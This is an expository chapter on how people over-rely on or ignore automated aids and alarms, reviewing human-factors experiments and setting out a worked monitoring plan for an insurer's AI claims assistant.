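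Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell which alarms are true. Suppose 75% are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who matches the rate by answering three in four at random is right only 62.5% of the time, because they ignore some true alarms and still answer some false ones.

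Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found less probability matching. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant while a monitor checked containers of the plant's product. A red light meant a container was faulty, and a green light meant it was fine. The students had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass, and had no other way to check it. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one.

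The monitor always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were true, depending on the group. The students learned about the monitor from 100 practice containers with feedback, and then saw the exact figures.

The average response rates looked like probability matching in the groups where no more than half of the alarms were true. But in the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 students either answered at least 90% of the alarms or ignored at least 90%. The other 21 used a mixed strategy. The table shows how often these 21 students answered, and how often someone answering at random at the same rate would be right. It leaves out the 90% group, in which nobody used a mixed strategy.

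| Share of alarms that are true | Best response | Right with the best response | Alarms answered by students with mixed strategies | Right at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore all | 90% | 20% | 74% |
| 30% | Ignore all | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| 50% | Either | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 70% | Answer all | 70% | 84% | 64% |

Ignoring alarms was therefore the right response in two of the groups. It also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in the groups with fewer true alarms did more of it. A cry-wolf effect is not necessarily disuse, and some students in these groups answered too many alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students may have been reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

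The same behaviour would be dangerous where missing an event is much worse than responding needlessly. The hospital monitor described earlier gave 1,080 alarms in 10,000 checks, and 90 of them were true. Under the assumptions used there, every alarm was worth answering. A nurse who answered a random 8% of alarms, to match the share that were true, would answer about 90 and reach only seven or eight of the 90 patients in trouble.

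Testers should report each person's response rate as well as the average. If a ward answers half its alarms, every nurse may be answering half, or half the nurses may be answering all of them and the rest none. In the second case, patients' safety depends on who is on duty. Testers should also measure how long people take to respond. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. A test that counted only whether they responded could have missed this difference.

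The test should also give people the same chance to check an alarm as they have at work. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants look up the data behind each alarm, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. This result held in the third experiment, where checking took more work, but not in the fourth, where participants had an additional task. Nurses who ignore alarms in a test that doesn't let them look at the patient may therefore behave quite differently on the ward.

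### When the alarm is silent

People can disuse an alarm by ignoring it when it sounds, or by continuing to check for themselves when it is silent, even though its silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, call acting on an alarm *compliance* and refraining from action during its silence *reliance*. Elsewhere, "reliance" usually covers both.

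Compliance should depend on what share of alarms are true, and relaxing during silence should depend on how often silence means that all is well. These two rates can differ greatly in the same system. In the group where 90% of Manzey's red lights were true, only 41% of the green lights were right, because most of the containers were faulty. Under the payment rule, students in this group should have sent every container for reworking, whatever the light. Only two of them did so at nearly every green light. Most of the group responded well to the alarms but trusted the green light too much, and a single score for reliance would have hidden this difference.

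False alarms and misses also have different effects. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that misses made people less willing to relax when the alarm was silent, while false alarms reduced both this willingness and their response to alarms. However, in a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice with aids that were 55% to 100% reliable, both kinds of error affected both behaviors. False alarms had their larger effect on how people responded to alarms, and misses on whether they relaxed during silence.

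People who distrust an alarm's silence because of its false alarms are usually making a mistake. Suppose the hospital monitor's false-alarm rate doubled from 10% to 20%, with the same hit rate and base rate. The share of its alarms that were true would fall from about 8% to 4%, but when the monitor stayed silent, it would still be wrong only about once in 800 times, compared with once in 900 before. A nurse who began making extra checks while it was silent would gain almost nothing.

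One explanation for the wider effect of false alarms is that people notice them more than misses. Someone who responds to a false alarm finds nothing wrong, but may never learn that the aid missed something. But Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, cite evidence that false alarms can cause more disuse than misses even when experimenters make both errors equally noticeable. They tested whether people prefer an aid that is as cautious as they are. Participants screened simulated baggage under a points system that encouraged them to report many threats, few threats or neither extreme. They did not tend to agree more with an aid that shared their bias.

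The timing of errors affects test results. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, had people steer a simulated agricultural vehicle while an imperfect system warned them of collisions. Participants rated the system's reliability lower when its errors were more recent, as in the ship experiments described earlier. Older adults also adapted to the system's characteristics, but took longer. They seemed willing to use automation if it was reliable enough to reduce their workload. Someone running a short test could mistake their slower learning for a lasting dislike of automation.

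In Manzey's experiment, the differences between the groups also grew with practice. Students in the 10% group answered fewer alarms during the second 100 containers than during the first, so a test given on the first day would have understated the cry-wolf effect.

Warnings can also be useful when their timing is poor. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed young drivers dashcam videos and asked them to press a key for the side of the road where a hazard appeared. When beeps began half a second before the hazard, the drivers responded 77 milliseconds after it appeared, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and hazard began together. Beeps that came a tenth of a second late still led to faster responses than no beeps. Accuracy fell by about 3% with the earliest beeps but stayed above 90%.

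That experiment doesn't show how drivers would react to false alarms, because every video contained a hazard. But Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without them, even at false-alarm rates above 20%. Drivers who switch off a warning system because it is often wrong may be giving up a benefit.

### Overridden clinical alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. A doctor *overrides* an alert by dismissing it and continuing with the order. A high override rate may mean that doctors are disusing the software, that most of its alerts are unhelpful, or that doctors have no time to read them.

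Workload can considerably affect whether people respond to alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using a patient monitor's default alarm limits with 15 using limits adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across all 30, the correlation between perceived workload and response rate was −0.54. That figure includes the difference between the two groups, so it doesn't show that workload alone caused the missed responses. People with fewer alarms may have more time for each one, but they may also have more reason to believe it.

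To separate disuse from justified overrides, a hospital must know which alerts warranted a response. Suppose doctors receive 1,000 drug alerts in a month and override 900. Two pharmacists review every alert without seeing what the doctor did, using only the information available at the time. They judge that 120 of the alerts warranted a change to the order.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Total |
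|---|---|---|---|
| Change needed | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| No change needed | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The doctors overrode 90% of the alerts, and about 96% of those overrides were justified. They still disused a third of the useful advice, because they overrode 40 of the 120 alerts that mattered. They also followed 20 alerts that they should have overridden, which is misuse.

The share of overrides that are justified is a poor measure of disuse because it depends heavily on the quality of the alerts. If a doctor dismissed all 1,000 alerts without reading them, 88% of those overrides would be justified, not far below the 96% in the table, but the doctor would miss every useful alert. The share of useful alerts that doctors follow is a much better measure. It would be zero for that doctor and is 67% for the doctors in the table.

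Reviewing a small sample of overrides would not measure this well, because the pharmacists should expect only four or five unjustified overrides in a random 100. They also need to review some of the alerts that doctors followed. Otherwise, they can't calculate what share of the useful alerts doctors ignored.

Even a full review will miss some cases. A doctor may override a warning about kidney damage but order an extra blood test because of it, so the alert has helped although the log records an override. Another doctor may dismiss a warning within half a second, too quickly to have read it, and turn out to be right. The pharmacists would call that override justified, but the doctor would have dismissed an important alert in the same way. Recording how long each alert stayed open and what the doctor did next would help identify both cases.

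### Benefits that nobody records

When someone ignores good advice, the resulting mistake usually looks like an ordinary human error, whereas following bad advice leaves a record of both the advice and the mistake. If the aid was switched off, there may be no advice to compare the mistake with. Disasters after ignored alarms are an exception, but they reveal only the cases in which disuse did the most harm.

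An organisation can look for the benefit lost through disuse by running the aid in the background and storing its advice. Suppose a screener judges 1,000 images without help and gets 80% right, while a program judges the same images and gets 90% right. The screener makes 200 mistakes and, if their errors are independent, the program is right on about 180 of those images.

Following the program every time would have reduced the total number of mistakes from 200 to 100. The program was right on 90% of the images that the screener got wrong, but it was wrong on 80 images that the screener got right. An investigator would therefore overestimate the benefit of using the program by looking only at the screener's mistakes, and underestimate it by looking only at the program's.

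In many jobs, the right answer is also missing for the cases in which people reject the software's advice. If software recommends a scan and the doctor declines, nobody learns what the scan would have shown. Some of these patients may return with symptoms, but they aren't representative of the rest, and others may go to a different hospital. A better method is to pick some of the rejected recommendations at random and have a specialist review them soon enough to order the scan if it is needed.

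Disuse can be expensive even when it causes no errors. With the invoice program that was 99.5% reliable, each check cost $4 and saved $2.50 on average, so a clerk who checked 10,000 invoices would waste about $15,000. If the clerk caught every mistake, the accounts would be correct and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

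## Correcting mistaken beliefs and poor use

A clerk who needlessly checks thousands of invoices may not know that the program is 99.5% reliable. Telling the clerk takes a minute, so it makes sense to try that before redesigning the screen or retraining anyone. But it won't help a clerk who already knows the figure and keeps checking because a manager punishes every mistake.

### Telling users the figure

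People can learn how reliable a system is from a stated figure, or by using it and finding out when it was wrong. These two ways of learning can lead to different decisions, a difference psychologists call the *description-experience gap*. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) looked for this gap in people using software that detects phishing emails, which pose as trustworthy messages to steal information. Their two experiments varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether they received feedback. Feedback brought trust closer to the detector's actual reliability, both in participants' ratings and in their behaviour, while a description raised only the ratings.

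In *Conveying automation reliability and automation error type*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2018) asked 510 people recruited online to sort 20 emails with a detector that was right 60% or 90% of the time. Some participants read the exact percentage, and some got immediate feedback. Feedback made people more accurate, but the percentage alone did not. When all of the 60% detector's errors were misses, people agreed with it too often, but feedback reduced this. That makes sense because people may never learn of a miss unless told.

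Users also have to work out for themselves how to act on a percentage. Someone who reads that a detector is 60% reliable still doesn't know which emails it got wrong, or whether they would do better alone. An instruction to check handwritten invoices but not typed ones, with the reliability figure for each kind, would be more useful to the invoice clerk.

Feedback has limits too. The two detectors in this experiment were easy to tell apart because one made eight errors in 20 emails and the other made two. Twenty cases would hardly help anyone tell a 99% reliable program from a 99.9% one, so users need a stated reliability figure when failures are rare. At work, someone also has to supply the feedback. A hospital could send each doctor a weekly list of the wrong orders they had signed and a pharmacist had caught.

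It is risky for a developer to quote too low a figure to keep users careful, because users may still be underestimating the aid days later, as people did in the experiments with false introductions.

### Explaining why the aid makes mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) report three studies in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Those who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

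An explanation of a system's errors gives people a reason to excuse them, however many there are. It can therefore correct disuse in one group of users and cause misuse in another. Explanations would probably be safer if they helped users decide which cases to check.

Suppose the dictation program gets 100 of 1,000 orders wrong on the ward, and 80 of these errors involve drugs whose names sound like another drug's. If 200 of the orders are for such drugs, the program gets 40% of those orders wrong and only 2.5% of the rest. A doctor who knows this can read the 200 orders closely and have a chance of catching 80 errors. Being told only that noise confuses the program doesn't help the doctor choose which orders to check, and may just make the doctor more forgiving of errors.

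### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Software can also show the basis of each recommendation so that users can judge it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people. On each of 120 missions, participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one, and was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% reliable for others.

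All participants saw the aid's final scores for the two vehicles. Half also saw how the aid had calculated the scores, including which hazards it had used, such as thunderstorms, and how much each had changed the score.

Participants who saw the calculations accepted good advice 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who saw the simpler display. Their correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds rather than 18, and they rated their workload at 53 out of 100 rather than 58. With the simpler display, people used good advice from the 65% reliable aid less than good advice from the 90% reliable one. With the calculations on screen, this difference was not significant.

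Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fuller display eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable aid. However, they counted good advice as correctly accepted only if the participant also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate, so choosing the recommended vehicle but wrongly suspecting an error in the scores counted as a failure. The fuller display may therefore have helped people understand the scores, whether or not it also made them less likely to reject good advice.

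Seeing the calculations did not help people reject wrong advice from the better aid, which was 90% reliable. People rejected 65% of its wrong advice with the calculations and 67% without them. Those who saw the less reliable aid's calculations rejected 76% of its wrong advice. Users of the better aid may have looked less closely at the same display, but the researchers didn't record where anyone looked. The better aid also made errors on only about 12 of its 120 missions, and some of those errors didn't affect the recommendation, so each participant had few chances to reject wrong advice.

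Language models can explain their answers in words, with mixed results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, in words or as a heatmap, their accuracy barely changed (49%) but their confidence rose.

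Explanations did much better with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Four groups of 20 people each answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. The table's last column shows how accurate each group would be with an AI that was right 90% of the time, if people responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the study.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they corrected | Accuracy | Accuracy with a 90% reliable AI |
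|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 59% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 85% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 65% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 53% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, and the group that saw them was the only one to outperform the AI, which was 60% reliable. If the AI were 90% reliable, though, all four groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer.

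Explanations may have helped more with the LSAT because people could check them against the text of the question. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, and much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong.

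### Practising with failures

People who have never seen an aid fail have little reason to study its explanations. In an experiment with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed some participants the aid making wrong diagnoses during training and told others only that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, but still not all of them. The experiment, with 24 participants, was too small to show whether such training also stops people from acting on wrong diagnoses.

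Failure training can backfire. If trainers include 4 failures in 20 practice cases, users may conclude that the aid is 80% reliable when it is really 99% reliable, so trainers should tell users that they chose the cases on purpose. Practising with one kind of failure can also leave people unprepared for another. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen the GPS fail before, but those failures had been obvious.

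Another remedy is to hand the task back to people for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a gauge-watching task like the one in the 1992 experiment. All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the gauges themselves for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. This worked whether the researchers handed the task back to everyone in a group or only to those who had been monitoring poorly.

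The extra work could be dangerous at a busy moment, so an employer should schedule manual periods for quiet times. The experiment ended less than an hour after the manual period, so it does not show how often people would need another.

Airports use test cases to keep baggage screeners alert. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows a message that it was a test after the screener responds or lets the bag pass. Screeners therefore see threats more often than passengers bring them, and the airport gets a continuous record of how many they catch.

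The planted errors suggested earlier for measuring misuse of the dictation program could keep doctors alert in the same way. If the program became 99% reliable, a doctor who signed 50 orders a week would see a wrong one every two weeks on average. Planting one error a week would triple the rate of errors the doctor saw. But a doctor who counted the planted errors would think the program was about 97% reliable, so the weekly feedback should list planted errors separately from real ones.

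In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These experiments are compatible with that conclusion. Ordinary practice with a reliable aid mostly teaches people that checking is unnecessary. Failure training and manual periods give people a different experience, and in the experiments they reduced poor monitoring but didn't eliminate it. Paying people to be careful also helped only partly, since participants in the film-question experiments still did worse with the AI than without it when money was at stake.

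### Displayed confidence and forced pauses

An AI assistant can display its confidence in each answer to help users decide which answers to check. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw continually updated confidence values made more accurate decisions about ice on the aircraft than pilots who had a single overall reliability figure.

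People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they would use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide when to verify an answer. They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable, and said that high confidence in a wrong answer would damage their trust and discourage them from using the chatbot again.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the level of detail at which a language model's uncertainty was displayed changed how often participants verified its answers. One design reduced their use of outside sources, possibly because they felt able to judge the answer from the display. Less checking would be an improvement only if the displayed uncertainty were a good guide to errors. For the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

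In the LSAT experiment, displaying probabilities seems to have made people rely less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted fewer of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so their accuracy hardly changed. With only 20 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. On the visual puzzles, another group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%, but was not significantly better than the other groups with AI help.

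Software could use the probabilities itself instead of leaving people to interpret them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if software had used the AI's answer whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and the participant's answer otherwise. They used answers they had already collected, so the rule still needs to be tested on new people.

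Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared other ways of making people think about an AI's advice. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the LSAT advice was wrong. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the advice. Another saw highlights on the words the model was least certain about. A third saw the AI's reasoning but had to work out the answer it implied. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's LSAT answer when it differed from their own.

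| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. They also appear to have reduced useful reliance, although those drops were not statistically significant. If the drop with highlighting is real, highlighting would lower accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements, even if everyone who resisted wrong advice already had the right answer.

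The disclaimer did best, significantly improving the ratio of useful to harmful reliance. But it had no such effect on the bean estimates, and people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it. The bean estimates also gave clearer evidence that an intervention can reduce both useful and harmful reliance. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%.

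Delays had different effects depending on when they came. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people 30 science questions with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and asked them to rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each question. In one group, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer. This pause reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose. In another group, people whose trust was below 5 saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. The message was untrue and did little good. The researchers used this delay only to counter disuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether waiting before advice would reduce overreliance.

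The researchers also varied when people saw explanations, in experiments that included doctors making diagnoses. When trust was low, giving reasons for the AI's answer reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, giving reasons the answer might be wrong reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Explanations that appeared every time generally helped less. These comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have affected which people reached them, so the groups were not strictly comparable.

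*AI Watchdog* mentions three other interventions meant to make people stop and think. None reduced the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Staff may therefore stop using the assistant if their employer imposes such interventions on every case.

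### A monitoring plan for a deployed system

Suppose a travel insurer has 40 claims handlers who decide 6,000 claims a month. An AI assistant recommends whether to pay each claim and was right 95% of the time in tests on the insurer's own claims. The insurer could keep the following records.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, stated confidence and software version | Measuring each version's reliability and whether its confidence helps to identify errors |
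| Type of claim | Calculating separate figures for medical claims, lost baggage and so on |
| Handler's decision, time taken and documents opened | Measuring how often handlers accept advice and how much they check |
| Reviewer's decision on a sample of claims | Finding wrong advice that handlers accepted and right advice they rejected |
| Handlers' estimates of the assistant's reliability | Calculating the reliability gap |

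The reviewer should decide a random sample of claims without seeing the recommendation or the handler's decision. To estimate the share of wrong advice that handlers accept, w, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the sample must contain this many wrong recommendations:

n = 1.96² × w(1 − w) ÷ 0.1²

The number of wrong recommendations required is largest when w is 50%, at 96. If w is 20%, 61 are enough, but the insurer doesn't know w in advance and should plan for 96. The assistant gives one wrong recommendation in 20, so the reviewer would have to examine about 1,920 claims to find 96.

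This formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but some handlers will check much more carefully than others. If each handler contributes m wrong recommendations to the sample, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same handler, the sample is worth only

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent decisions. With a correlation of 0.2, the insurer would need about 150 wrong recommendations from its 40 handlers to match 96 independent ones. That means reviewing 3,000 claims, or 1,000 a month for three months. At five minutes per claim, the work would take about 83 hours a month.

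The insurer should ask handlers for their estimates before they first use the assistant, again after a month, and then once a quarter. A suitable question is "Of the next 100 recommendations on medical claims, how many will be right?" Handlers should answer individually and at random times, so that a recent error doesn't distort the average. They should answer before the insurer publishes its latest reliability figure, or they may just repeat it.

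Suppose the first quarter's sample contains 150 wrong recommendations and handlers accepted 90 of them, or 60%. Allowing for the correlation, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%. Handlers also rejected 114 of the 2,850 right recommendations, or 4%. On average, they estimate the assistant's reliability at 98%, so the reliability gap is plus 3 points.

The insurer might respond by adding a pause after every recommendation. Suppose the pause reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45%, but raised rejection of right advice from 4% to 5%. Over 6,000 claims, handlers would avoid 45 errors and make 57 new ones. If the records show that most of the assistant's errors occur when its stated confidence is low, the insurer could add the pause only to low-confidence recommendations.

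To test the pause, the insurer should use it on a random half of each handler's eligible claims, so that differences between handlers don't distort the result. The insurer would need about 170 wrong recommendations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45%. If all claims were eligible, collecting that many would take nearly seven months at 1,000 reviews a month. Limiting the test to low-confidence claims would be quicker if the assistant makes more errors on them.

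The insurer should repeat the measurements whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or the rules for paying claims. A new type of policy or a large intake of new handlers is also a reason to repeat them.

The monthly reviews can reveal changes that nobody announced. A sample of 1,000 claims should contain about 50 wrong recommendations. If nothing has changed, the number will fall outside the range of 37 to 63 in about one month in 20. A number above that range suggests that the assistant has become less reliable, while a number below it suggests that the assistant has improved and that handlers may be checking too much.

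A change in handlers' behaviour is harder to interpret. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* proposes software that observes users' choices and prompts them only when it detects too much or too little trust. But Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict moments of high or low trust from records of people's interactions alone. If handlers suddenly open fewer documents, the claims may have become easier, so the insurer should ask handlers for new estimates and review more claims before deciding that they have become complacent.
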